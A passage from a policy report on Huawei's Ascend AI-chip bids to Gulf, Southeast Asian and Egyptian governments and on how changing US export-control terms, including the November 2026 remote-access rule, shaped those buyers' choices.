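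By July 2025 Huawei had offered the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand its older Ascend 910B chips, but only in the low thousands. Going by Epoch AI's rating of the 910C, which is twice as powerful, 3,000 of the 910B chips would have about as much computing power as 1,200 Nvidia H100s. The Bangkok Post reported that the two Gulf states had just struck deals for well over a million Nvidia and AMD chips over several years.

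However, the Commerce Department had not yet approved shipments of the promised American chips, and US officials had not agreed on the conditions. A government that wanted faster approval or easier terms had good reason to be seen talking to Huawei.

The UAE apparently didn't try this. Organisations there, including the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, showed no interest in the 910B, according to unnamed sources cited by the Bangkok Post. A few thousand old chips would have added little to a 5GW campus, and buying them could have put the American deal at risk.

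Saudi Arabia seemed more open. One source said talks with the Saudi Data and AI Authority, a government agency, were advanced, but the agency said the matter was outside its current scope. The kingdom had long worked with Huawei on AI, yet a state-backed Saudi AI fund had said it would divest from China if the United States asked. Different parts of the Saudi government may therefore have wanted different things, and the fund's statement suggests that at least one would have accepted a strict security condition.

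Huawei's approaches gave American supporters of the Gulf deals an argument for moving quickly. The Saudi talks may therefore have helped Humain get its licence that November, though nobody has shown that they did. The status of the talks in Thailand, whose AI projects relied on Nvidia, was unclear. Because the American conditions were still undecided, the three governments had little to object to, and none of them publicly objected to a particular term.

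### Malaysia's withdrawn announcement

On 19 May 2025, six days after the US warned about Huawei's Ascend chips, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, spoke at the launch of a "sovereign" AI cloud (one under national control). She said it ran on eight Ascend chips, according to Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia's MITI says govt not involved in AI project*. Skyvast, which ran the cloud, and the Chinese company Leadyo planned to deploy 3,000 chips by 2026. The US-ASEAN Business Council noted reports that the Prime Minister's Office and the communications ministry would be among the first users.

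Free Malaysia Today's *Govt not involved in local AI project with Huawei, says ministry* (2025) describes the 3,000 units as servers. At eight accelerators per server, that would be 24,000 chips, far more than Huawei was offering anyone else that year. The other accounts refer to 3,000 chips, which is much more plausible.

Sacks posted on X that the launch proved China was gaining ground in AI, although eight chips were fairly weak evidence of that. Shortly afterwards, about a day after the announcement, the communications ministry withdrew Teo's remarks without explanation. On 21 May the trade ministry said that the government had not developed, endorsed or coordinated the project. Huawei said that it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had bought none.

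The trade ministry's denial is a little hard to reconcile with the memorandum that the digital ministry publicised in April, in which Huawei and Skyvast agreed to promote a sovereign cloud with Ascend chips. Officials probably welcomed their association with the project until it became a liability.

Malaysia may have retreated for fear of breaking US export rules, but US tariffs were a larger problem for it at the time. It was negotiating over a 24 per cent tariff, which President Trump had temporarily cut to 10 per cent, and he was considering a tariff of at least 25 per cent on all chip imports. Malaysia had exported $16.2 billion worth of chips to the United States in 2024, almost a fifth of all American chip imports. The expected penalty for choosing Huawei (s in the bargaining formula) therefore included possible damage to a much larger trade, as well as any fine for using the chips.

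The government gave up very little when it backed away, because it had ordered nothing. The episode shows that the government would disown a private project under American pressure, but is weaker evidence of how Malaysia would act once it had money to spend and a project of its own.

### Malaysia's objection to the CLOUD Act

In its 2026 budget, Malaysia's government set aside 2 billion ringgit, a little under $500 million, for a sovereign AI cloud. As its reason, it has most often cited the US CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data held by US technology companies, even when it is stored abroad. The communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, had cited the law in September 2025 as a reason to study a sovereign cloud, The Sun reported.

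Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim made the same objection in July 2026, according to Bernama's *Malaysia Needs Sovereign Cloud To Safeguard Critical Security And Personal Data* (2026). He said Trump had claimed that companies established in the United States have the right to "get all the data" from countries where they invest. That overstates the law, which gives powers to American authorities, not to the companies. But the worry is reasonable, since American authorities could order a US company that stores Malaysian government files to hand them over.

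The objection applies more to American cloud companies than to American chips, because Nvidia does not normally hold the data that customers process on chips they have bought. Malaysia could therefore address most of the objection without buying from Huawei, by putting Nvidia accelerators in a data centre run by a Malaysian company. A cloud run by Amazon or Microsoft would be harder to accept, even if its data centres were in Kuala Lumpur.

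Malaysian rules already reduce the risk. According to *Gobind*, a Lowyat.NET article summarising a parliamentary reply by the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, confidential and restricted government data may be stored only in domestic private or hybrid clouds, and the government holds the encryption keys so that a foreign provider cannot read the data by itself. These rules cover data in storage and in transit, but an AI model usually has to work on decrypted text, so the government still has a reason to want control of the machines that run it.

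In April 2026 Anwar said that the sovereign cloud would cover only matters of national security, and that Malaysia would not stop Google, Microsoft or Amazon from building their own clouds, according to Malay Mail's *Foreign tech firms must train Malaysians under investment rule, says Anwar* (2026). He wanted a part of the government's computing that no foreign state could reach, but he does not seem to have wanted to push American companies out of the country. The choice of chip supplier was still open.

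### Huawei's chips and the American offer to Malaysia

In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that Malaysia was leaning towards Huawei. The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning* reported that the government was seriously considering basing its sovereign AI cloud on the Ascend 910C. The newer 950 was still in limited production. Unnamed sources did not know how many chips Malaysia would buy, and Wang (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*, reported that nobody had announced a supplier.

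The 910C was one of the chips Washington had warned about by name, so a purchase would have openly defied the warning. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Malaysia weighs Huawei chips for sovereign AI, Bloomberg reports* that no government had yet done so. One person familiar with the discussions said Malaysia regarded the choice as purely commercial.

Huawei's existing ties to the project's manager gave it an advantage that had little to do with the chip. State-linked Telekom Malaysia manages the project, according to Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*, and already works closely with Huawei on cloud infrastructure, so its engineers would have had less to learn than engineers starting from nothing. Sacks and Nvidia worry about this kind of lock-in, but here it began with ordinary cloud equipment, years before any Ascend sale.

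The most detailed account of the American response, 최's *말레이시아, 美 경고에도 화웨이 AI 칩 채택 검토*, summarises Bloomberg's report that US officials were deeply concerned about Malaysia using Huawei equipment to process secret information from other governments. A State Department spokesperson warned that authoritarian governments could control or manipulate untrustworthy suppliers. American officials could therefore threaten to share less intelligence with Malaysia, a form of pressure that does not depend on export law.

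Officials from Malaysia's National Security Council planned to visit Washington at the end of September. The government was also considering a different form of tender that would let Nvidia and other American companies bid more directly. Malaysia seems to have had a usable Chinese offer and wanted to see what the Americans would offer in response. It would have had no reason to take these steps if it had simply wanted to leave American suppliers.

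Anwar still described the sovereign cloud as a plan when he presented the 2027 budget on 9 October, according to The Rakyat Post's *Budget 2027* (2026). On 18 November he and Trump announced that their countries would cooperate on it. Morningstar's *U.S. Offers $50 Million to Support Malaysia's Sovereign AI Cloud Initiative* (2026) reported that Washington said it intended to provide $50 million in financing, along with technical assistance and training. The $50 million is about a tenth of the project's budget and would buy about 1,750 Blackwell chips at Business Recorder's price.

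Malaysia will control the design, procurement and operation of the cloud, according to The Business Times' *US, Malaysia to strengthen sovereign AI cloud development*. The infrastructure and data will stay in the country, under Malaysian law and in Malaysia's "possession, custody and control". The CLOUD Act uses almost the same words to define which data an American provider must hand over, so the drafters were probably answering Anwar's objection.

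The published terms mention possible participation by US companies, subject to Malaysian procurement rules, but do not require Malaysia to exclude Huawei. Its Ascend 910C could in principle still be chosen, or Telekom Malaysia could use both American and Chinese chips, although American funding makes a cloud built entirely on Ascend chips less likely.

The timing is consistent with Huawei's bid having improved the American offer. But Washington had another reason to be generous. Its new licence requirement for chip shipments to Malaysia took effect the next day, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (2026), and the money may have been partly meant to make the requirement easier to accept. In either case, Malaysia gained support for one project while its whole data centre industry faced stricter security conditions.

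Malaysia's broader policy has been to keep both suppliers. The home minister, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, said in 2025 that the country had "chosen to work with both", Fortune reported. That November the trade minister spoke of access to AI chips from both the United States and China, according to The Sun's *Malaysia adopts neutral approach to AI chip access for data centres* (2025). In an interview published in November 2026, Anwar said he would enforce American chip conditions but not block Chinese data centres, according to The Rakyat Post's *Anwar* (2026). Malaysia has joined the China-led World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, and Anwar is open to joining Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain pact.

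Malaysia has resisted giving the United States a say in whom it buys from. Its trade agreement with the United States commits it to using communications suppliers that do not compromise security. Teo told parliament that this required Malaysia only to consult Washington and gave no one a veto, according to Newswav's *ART agreement*. It isn't clear whether the clause covers AI chips. Malaysia did accept a duty to stop chips reaching barred users, which adds some administrative work, but it objected when a condition threatened its control over its data, suppliers or Chinese investors.

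### Egypt's tender

In August 2026 Bloomberg revealed that Huawei had bid for an Egyptian government tender for AI data centres. The fullest account is an Arabic article in the Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية, *هواوي" تعرض على مصر بناء مراكز ذكاء اصطناعي.. وواشنطن تتحرك* (2026). Huawei proposed 1,408 Ascend 950 chips for a cloud to train models, and another 600 chips, either 950s or older 910Bs, for two inference clusters. It planned to build the infrastructure in 12 months. The training chips were the 950DT version, according to Stan's *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling* (2026).

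In 2025 Huawei would export only the 910B, but it was now willing to sell its newest chip abroad despite a shortage in China. This supports the view that Huawei will give up some domestic sales to win a first foreign customer, though bidding is a much smaller commitment than delivering the chips.

Besides chips, Huawei and its partner iFlytek offered to recognise people and vehicles by using a national population database, and to show a whole city on one screen. iFlytek is a Chinese company known for speech recognition and surveillance technology, and the United States put it on a trade blacklist in 2019. One slide in the companies' 102-page presentation displayed the badge of China's Ministry of Public Security as an example of such work. The data centres would serve the military, surveillance and other parts of the government.

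The State Department responded by trying to assemble a rival group of American companies, approaching Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft before the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, visited Cairo at the start of September. Egypt had not been a priority for American AI companies or the Trump administration's AI diplomacy until then. Huawei's bid drew American attention even though the entire order equals only a few hundred of Nvidia's best chips.

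The American side has no obvious disadvantage on chips, because matching Huawei's hardware should be cheap. Huawei's 2,008 chips would cost $40 million to $64 million at full price, assuming $20,000 to $32,000 per 950DT. If 297 B300s can do the same 4-bit calculations, they would cost about $12 million at Epoch AI's guess of $40,000 each. Matching the memory bandwidth of Huawei's chips would take about 1,000 B300s, or $40 million. The American side's difficulty is combining companies, financing and software into a single offer for a client whose tender Huawei has already answered in detail.

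It may not have managed this. elDiarioAR's *El frente secreto de la IA* reported in September that there was no public record of the three companies agreeing to take part, or of a formal American bid. Egypt's communications minister, Raafat Hindi, did meet an American group of data centre developers. elDiarioAR adds that the meeting also involved the data centre developer Heka Data and covered scale, phases and investment, which sounds like an early conversation.

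Egypt also announced a data centre project with Nvidia technology on 9 September. The $1 billion plan is for 200MW, starting with 20MW and $200 million over three years, according to The Times of Israel's *Egypt to build $1b AI data center with Nvidia tech*. The partners are Vodafone Business, the Egyptian company Elsewedy Electric, and Cassava Technologies, Nvidia's main partner in Africa. They signed an agreement to set up a joint project on 8 September, according to Tanner's *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy Electric form Africa Data Centers Egypt*.

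The announcement is for a data centre that three companies will build, whereas Huawei had offered equipment and surveillance software to the state. Egypt could go ahead with both. The Times of Israel's headline describes the US as squeezing out China, but the article does not say that Egypt rejected Huawei's bid. No award of the tender had become public by September 2026.

The Nvidia project's $200 million budget is also small for a 20MW site. Heim estimates that each chip needs two kilowatts, so 20MW could run 10,000 B200s. At Business Recorder's price, $200 million would buy only about 7,000 Blackwells and leave nothing for the building. The companies may plan to leave part of the site empty, use much of the power for ordinary servers, or pay for the chips separately. Even 1,000 modern Nvidia accelerators would provide more computing power than Huawei's entire bid.

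Egypt appears to want both China and the United States as suppliers. It signed a joint declaration with China covering cloud computing, data centres, semiconductors and AI, but the two countries signed no concrete AI agreements. Egypt then met the Americans as soon as Xi had left. There is no public record of Egypt resisting a particular American term. Shipments of AI chips to Egypt have needed a US licence since 2023, so Washington could attach conditions, but it has not said what they would be.

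Bloomberg could not establish whether Washington would restrict how Egypt used American chips. If an American licence ruled out mass surveillance, and surveillance was the main thing the Egyptian government wanted, the cost of the condition (c) could wipe out most of the value of the deal. Huawei and iFlytek would then be offering something the Americans refused to sell, and weak chips would matter much less. Such a restriction would protect Egyptians from their own government, and it would be neither a security condition nor a safety obligation as this report uses those terms.

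### Whether Huawei has completed an Ascend export

As of September 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed a completed export of Ascend chips. Bloomberg had found none in July 2025, and a year later it described the Egyptian project as potentially the first known deal. It also wrote that Malaysia would be the first foreign government known to have officially chosen Chinese accelerators over American ones. The head of Huawei's Latin American cloud business said Huawei was studying whether to sell the 950 in the region, according to Stan.

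Some Ascend chips may nevertheless be in use abroad. Skyvast's cloud supposedly ran on eight of them, while Huawei said it had sold none in Malaysia. Both statements could be true if Skyvast got the chips from another company, such as Leadyo, or used them without owning them. Huawei could also install Ascend chips in its own foreign data centres without selling them, and its planned AI Cluster Service might require it to do so.

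The lack of sales has at least two possible explanations. Huawei may not have had enough good chips to offer, or buyers may not have wanted them given the price and legal risk. In 2025 the shortage was probably decisive, but that explanation became weaker once Huawei offered Egypt the 950DT. If Egypt and Malaysia both choose American suppliers, it will be harder to attribute the result to the shortage alone.

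### How the bids affected American terms

Huawei's bids seem to have helped buyers get attention and money from Washington more than lighter security conditions. The State Department tried to organise an American offer for Egypt, and Malaysia received a promise of $50 million and a statement that respected its control of its data. Neither government is known to have escaped a security condition. Malaysia's conditions became stricter in the same week, while its project was still open to bids.

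Bargaining theory would predict roughly this for small projects, if Washington can choose how to compete. To keep a buyer that has a usable alternative, the United States can drop a condition or add something valuable to the deal, and if it cares a lot about the condition, paying is the better choice. Fifty million dollars is also a small price for denying Huawei its first official foreign customer. Doing this for every country that invited a bid would be much more expensive, and other governments now have a reason to invite one.

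The evidence is thin. It covers only five countries, the two most important contests were unresolved when last reported, and most of what is known about the private talks comes from unnamed people. Many outlets covered the Malaysian and Egyptian stories, but they mostly summarised Bloomberg, and Mackenzie Hawkins worked on both Bloomberg reports, so the coverage provides far less independent confirmation than the number of articles suggests. Sources may also have wanted Washington to read that Malaysia was leaning towards Huawei. A Malaysian official could have hoped to get a better American offer, and an American official could have hoped to win more support for exports.

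The known cases also leave out governments that ruled out Huawei at once or bought from Nvidia without asking other suppliers, so they overrepresent countries where Huawei had a chance. They cannot show how often a buyer would leave American suppliers because of a condition attached to a deal, and no buyer is known to have done so.

The nearest evidence on safety obligations is a speech Anwar gave in April 2026, when he opened a Huawei AI laboratory in Kuala Lumpur. He said that Malaysia would welcome technology from East and West but would not give up decisions about how its data was governed or how its public institutions used AI. "The rules will be made in Malaysia," he said, according to Malay Mail's *'The rules will be made in Malaysia'* (2026). He was not talking about tests for dangerous capabilities or reports of large training runs, but an American licence that imposed such duties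 directly could meet the same objection, even if they cost very little to carry out. Malaysia's digital ministry is drafting an AI governance bill, and the country might accept similar duties more readily if its own parliament passed them and its own regulator received the reports.

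## What happened when the United States changed its terms

If many buyers were close to choosing Chinese hardware, stricter US terms should lead some of them to choose it. Washington has changed its terms several times since 2023, so we can look at what buyers did next, although other things also changed each time. The new US terms all concerned security conditions, and none added a safety obligation.

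### G42's break with Huawei

G42 used to run Huawei equipment and hold shares in Chinese technology companies, including ByteDance. In 2023 the United States extended its chip licensing to the Gulf, so G42 needed US permission for the Nvidia chips it wanted. That December its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board.

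Outsiders can confirm only part of this. Microsoft's investment and board seat are on the public record. The evidence that the equipment is gone comes mainly from G42 and from officials who dealt with it, and neither government is known to have published an inspection. Microsoft said that binding assurances to both governments backed the partnership, but the text of those assurances is not public. Some members of Congress doubted G42's intentions. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, then chairman of the House Select Committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on the company over alleged links to the Chinese military, which G42 denied.

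The case counts against the backfill argument, because G42 already had a working relationship with Huawei and gave it up. The Commerce Department did not approve G42's purchase of up to 35,000 Blackwell-class chips until November 2025, nearly two years after Xiao's interview. A company that saw Huawei as a good source of AI chips would probably have kept that option open until it had the American licence.

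But Huawei had little to offer in 2023, when its accelerators were scarce even in China. G42 was therefore mostly giving up other kinds of Chinese equipment rather than a real alternative to Nvidia. It also got both Microsoft's money and a better chance of a licence, and nobody can say which mattered more. The UAE as a whole did not cut its ties with Chinese technology. Alibaba kept its data centre in Dubai, and G42 itself later built on Alibaba's Qwen models.

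### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have affected many more countries. About 18 close allies could have bought chips almost freely. Most other countries could have bought only roughly 50,000 H100-class chips each through 2027, unless the US government allowed them more. The UAE reportedly hoped to import ten times that many advanced chips in one year.

Foreign governments complained at once. The European Commission objected that the rule divided its member states, and Poland objected to being placed below Germany and France. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the rule that May, it cited the burden on industry, the harm to innovation and the tension with countries relegated to "second-tier" status, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*. BIS did not cite competition from Huawei, although Sacks was making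 that argument at the time.

No government is known to have turned to China because of the rule, but this proves very little, because no buyer ever had an order refused under it. The rule formally took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters did not have to comply until 15 May, as Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) explains. BIS announced the end of the rule on 13 May.

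During those four months, a sensible buyer would have complained, ordered Nvidia chips early and waited to see what the new president did, because all three were easier than switching to Huawei. Some of the protests also came from countries that were never likely to buy from Huawei. Poland, for example, wanted the same treatment as Germany, which a Chinese data centre would not have provided.

The episode shows that partner states can resist American terms even without a Chinese offer. They can complain jointly, and American chip companies that want the sales will lobby on the same side. It is unclear how much this pressure mattered, since the new administration might have scrapped its predecessor's rule anyway.

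### The warning about Ascend chips

On the day it dropped the Diffusion Rule, BIS issued three guidance documents. The guidance on Chinese chips made Huawei's offer riskier for buyers without changing the American one.

Huawei has been on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, since 2019. Under the foreign direct product rule, a factory therefore needs a US licence to make advanced chips for Huawei with American tools. BIS presumes that the factories making Ascend chips had no licence and so broke the law. General Prohibition Ten forbids anyone to buy, use, transport, finance or service an item they know is connected to a violation. A data centre in Kuala Lumpur that installs Ascend chips could therefore break US law even if it has never dealt with an American company.

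Within days BIS dropped the words "anywhere in the world" and warned of risks instead of declaring every use a violation. The new wording was more diplomatic, but its legal effect was probably much the same, since General Prohibition Ten applies outside the United States. The same reasoning would cover Huawei's later Ascend 950 if its makers used American tools.

China's commerce ministry responded on 21 May 2025 by warning that anyone who carried out the American measures, or helped to, could be breaking China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. A multinational bank asked to finance an Ascend data centre could therefore face legal trouble in the United States if it agreed, and in China if it refused and cited the American guidance.

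The earlier invented example of a ministry that wants a small inference project illustrates the effect on a buyer. The American offer was worth 20 and the Chinese offer 16.2, minus an expected American penalty of 2 for choosing it. The ministry would therefore accept conditions on the American offer that reduced its value by up to 5.8. If the guidance raises the expected penalty to 6, the Chinese offer is worth only 10.2 and the limit rises to 9.8. But if the ministry also expects to lose 3 to Chinese retaliation for turning Huawei down, the limit falls to 6.8. A buyer that gives no reason for its choice may avoid most of that retaliation.

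The size of the American penalty is unknown because no foreign government had openly bought Ascend chips by September 2026, so Washington had no such buyer to punish. Malaysia withdrew its announcement of an Ascend project about a week after the guidance. The warning may have prompted the withdrawal, but Malaysia was also negotiating over tariffs.

### The rule of November 2026

By 2026 the United States was easing its terms for some partner states and tightening them for others. In July it eased its controls on the UAE. The change covered technology for oil and gas production as well as AI chips, according to Hawkins. Four months later the United States tightened its terms for Southeast Asia.

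Companies in Malaysia and Singapore had until then been able to buy advanced Nvidia chips without a licence, provided they had no Chinese parent. BIS confirmed this condition in guidance in May 2026 (CM Trade Law, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). But Chinese companies could apparently still rent such chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this gap to the sudden rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the world's top importers of AI chips.

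The Commerce Department released the new rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. It changed the terms as follows.

| Transaction | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Selling advanced chips to a local company in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil | No licence | Licence |
| Selling them to a US-headquartered company in those countries | No licence | No licence, but monthly reports |
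| Supplying chips to a data centre anywhere that rents substantial computing power to Chinese companies | Generally treated as legal | Licence |
| Supplying chips that Chinese companies rent only to run product or content recommendations | Generally treated as legal | No licence, but a report |

BIS chose the five countries because it sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. The Secretary of Commerce can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that a licence requirement also applies to the UAE, with an exception for certain approved companies. BIS's summary of the rule does not mention the UAE, so these terms may carry over from the July arrangement for G42, its cloud division and eight American firms.

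The control on remote access applies worldwide once a data centre gives companies from China, or from other countries under a US arms embargo, access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of calculations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion 16-bit calculations per second, which gives it a score of 16,000, so the threshold is 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch for the same figure. A B300 scores about 54,000 at its 4-bit speed, so about 220 B300s reach the threshold. They fill just over three Nvidia racks and draw less than half a megawatt, based on Heim's figure of two kilowatts per chip.

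BIS counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a Chinese customer's work over several sites. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator needs authorisation if it begins to use chips it already owns to serve Chinese customers above the threshold. The control also covers a non-Chinese customer that trains models for a Chinese company.

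Sellers must obtain records of how a data centre checks its customers and their owners. If the operator will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the Chinese customers, according to Holland & Knight. This gives Nvidia and the server makers a strong reason to drop any buyer whose customers are hard to identify.

Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold got 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS promised only to judge applications case by case. Morrison Foerster notes a separate 30-day allowance for some shipments already on their way. It also notes that the comment period runs to 19 January 2027, so operators must apply while the terms could still change.

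BIS also claims that part of the ban is not new. It says the 2023 controls already covered chips exported to a data centre where a Chinese remote user had more than half of the computing power. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster considers the claim contestable. BIS's claim makes it uncomfortable for a Malaysian operator to apply for a licence, because the application may reveal past business that BIS, the licensing agency, regards as illegal.

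Washington put pressure on governments as well as companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that it might respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower standing in the export control system. These threats make it riskier for a government to reject the American terms, whether or not it buys anything from China.

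BIS justifies the control partly on the grounds that advanced AI could help develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. These are also AI safety concerns, but the rule is still a security condition because its requirements depend entirely on who the customer is. However, it requires data centres to record who their customers are and how much computing power some of them use, so requiring these operators to give notice of large training runs would probably cost them less now than a year earlier.

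### The first two weeks

Nvidia reacted faster than any government. According to CNA, server makers such as Dell and Supermicro told buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia would not let their orders ship. People familiar with the halt did not know whether it was temporary, but Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026), published on 1 December, called it a temporary suspension. An executive at a cloud provider complained that the 90 days were running out and nobody knew how to apply for a licence.

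Some of the bankers behind Aolani's planned project for ByteDance also stopped issuing credit, and ByteDance might drop the deal. Such projects can easily lose money. The French investment bank Natixis cites a cost model in which a largely debt-financed cluster of B200 chips breaks even only if customers rent it for about 80 per cent of each month, according to The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom*.

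Natixis estimates that 32 per cent of working data centre capacity in the four Southeast Asian countries has Chinese owners or tenants. The share is about 15 per cent in Singapore and more than 45 per cent in Malaysia and Thailand. If every unidentified tenant were Chinese, the regional figure would be 63 per cent. A typical operator that lost tenants equal to Malaysia's Chinese share could not keep more than 80 per cent of its capacity in use unless it replaced them. These shares cover all kinds of data centre, though, and the rule does not cover many ordinary servers.

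So Asian providers tried to sell their spare capacity to American buyers, according to Ronit Jain, who runs the computing exchange Liquid Compute. He was speaking in a Bloomberg interview carried in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. On his company's index, the rental price of a B300 fell 7 per cent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. This is weak evidence that the rule did damage, because the price had already been falling in October and was still 58 per cent higher than a year before. Jain also has a business interest in drawing attention to a market he wants to organise.

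Malaysia chose to comply but did not block Chinese data centres. Days before the rule, its trade minister had announced that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. American pressure over smuggling may therefore have changed Malaysian policy before Washington changed the formal terms.

The expected damage to Malaysia's economy is small. In the bank CIMB's worst case, growth in 2027 is 0.19 percentage points lower. Malaysia relies heavily on data centres for new investment, but most of the money in an AI data centre goes on imported equipment, which adds little to national output. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* reports that Lim Siew Khee of the brokerage CGS International expects slower AI investment into 2027, mainly in Malaysia and Thailand, as investors wait for clarity on licences. But she thinks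 business clouds and national AI projects will keep the wider sector growing.

No company or government in the five countries is known to have replaced a blocked Nvidia order with Huawei chips by the start of December 2026. Malaysia was already considering Huawei's Ascend chips for its sovereign cloud before the rule, so a purchase there would not by itself show that it was responding to the rule.

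### Why so few buyers could have switched

Two weeks is far too little time for a company to replace its chip supplier. A buyer would have to negotiate with Huawei, redesign its racks and cooling, and move its software from CUDA to CANN. The buyer would also be foolish to switch before learning whether BIS will grant its licence.

Huawei's chips would not solve the most urgent problem for many of these operators, which is a shortage of customers who may legally use the Nvidia chips they already have. Installing Ascends would also do little to keep their Chinese tenants, who came to Malaysia for Nvidia chips they could not buy at home. Those tenants can get Ascends in China, though supply is limited. The new control on Nvidia-type hardware would not cover Ascends, but the 2025 guidance would.

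The rule may also have made Ascends harder to get. Natixis, citing the Institute for Progress, reports that China rents 23 per cent of its computing power abroad in 2026, about two-thirds of it in Southeast Asia, or around 15 per cent of China's total. If Chinese companies lose much of their Southeast Asian capacity, they will want more Huawei chips at home, and Huawei will have fewer to export. The rule also tightens checks on foreign factories that make chips for Chinese designers. That could push some designers towards SMIC, where they would compete with Huawei for production.

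American cloud companies also reduce the rule's effect on Malaysia. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can still bring advanced chips into the country without a licence, so a Malaysian bank that wants AI services can rent them from an American data centre in Johor. In the bargaining formula, this gives the buyer a second fallback besides Huawei. A local company that turns down a licence because the conditions are too heavy cannot own the chips, but its customers can still use them. The November rule therefore does not show how Malaysia would react if its only choices were to accept heavy conditions, buy from China or go without.

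The exemption does much less for a government that wants its own infrastructure. Malaysia objects to American clouds because US authorities can demand the data they hold, and the rule favours those clouds. Resentment is perhaps most likely to build here, although Washington's offer to support the sovereign cloud, announced the day before the rule took effect, may have lessened it.

Several other events in the same month also make the responses hard to interpret. President Trump was on his way to meet Xi Jinping when the rule came out, and The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) notes that he often takes action against Beijing before such meetings. Buyers who know this may expect him to bargain the rule away. Days earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned amid a scandal involving Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing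 Nvidia chips to China. He returned after 11 days. Nvidia's halt may be due as much to fear of another scandal as to the text of the rule.

The way the rule was written adds to the uncertainty and gives buyers a reason to wait for corrections. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took the unusual step of stating that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) that he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. Analysts have pointed out drafting errors and loopholes, including one that still lets Chinese companies lease data centres in the United States.

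### Whether the cost will come later

People who believe in backfill can fairly answer that they are concerned about the next round of purchases and never predicted a rush to Huawei within weeks. A Malaysian operator whose orders were frozen without warning may decide that its next data centre needs a second supplier, even if the licence eventually arrives. By then Huawei may have far more to sell, as in Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030. The United States may also add more restrictions. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) reports that lawmakers want to put several export control measures into the annual defence bill.

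Unpredictable US terms may do more damage than any single condition, because a buyer can estimate the cost of an inspection or a monthly report much more easily than the risk that Washington will change the terms after a data centre is built. The UAE gained licence-free access in the same year that Malaysia lost it, and even G42's access could lapse in April 2027. A government that has watched both cases could reasonably pay for some Chinese capacity as insurance, even if the chips are worse.

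A weakness of the argument is that its supporters can explain any quiet period by saying it is too early. It would be more convincing if they said in advance what they expect to see and by when. The clearest sign would be local companies in the five countries ordering Ascend chips in numbers comparable to the Nvidia orders they lost, followed by confirmed deliveries. New data centres designed around Huawei's racks would be an earlier sign, because an owner settles the power and cooling before buying the chips. Chinese tenants bringing their own Ascends to Malaysia would be a more ambiguous sign. They would spread Huawei's hardware and train local engineers on it, but Chinese companies, not a partner state, would have made the choice.

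Licence decisions after February 2027 will affect how we should interpret these signs. If BIS approves most applications quickly and buyers still move to Huawei, the conditions are probably driving them away. If BIS refuses or delays the applications, a move to Huawei would be little evidence of how heavy a condition buyers would accept in return for a licence, because they need chips from somewhere.

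Comparing Malaysia with Brazil and the Philippines could help to separate the causes. Brazil has the same licence requirement as Malaysia, but reports of Nvidia's halt mention only the four Southeast Asian countries. The Philippines is in the same region as Malaysia but is not among the five countries under the requirement. If Huawei's sales grew equally fast in the Philippines and Malaysia, price or Chinese financing would explain the growth better than the American rule.

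## Comparable bargains in lending, arms and nuclear exports

Nobody has confirmed an export of Huawei's Ascend chips, so evidence of what happens to American conditions once a rival is delivering in volume has to come from markets other than AI. China has been a major lender to poor countries since the 2000s, sells armed drones, and competes to build nuclear reactors.

These markets involve different kinds of demands. World Bank loans come with demands about economic policy and public administration, not security or safety. The drone case is mostly about a refusal to sell, and the F-35 fighter jet case is about a security condition. Nuclear export terms are the closest to safety obligations, because they are meant to stop a civilian technology from leading to catastrophe.

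### Chinese aid and World Bank conditions

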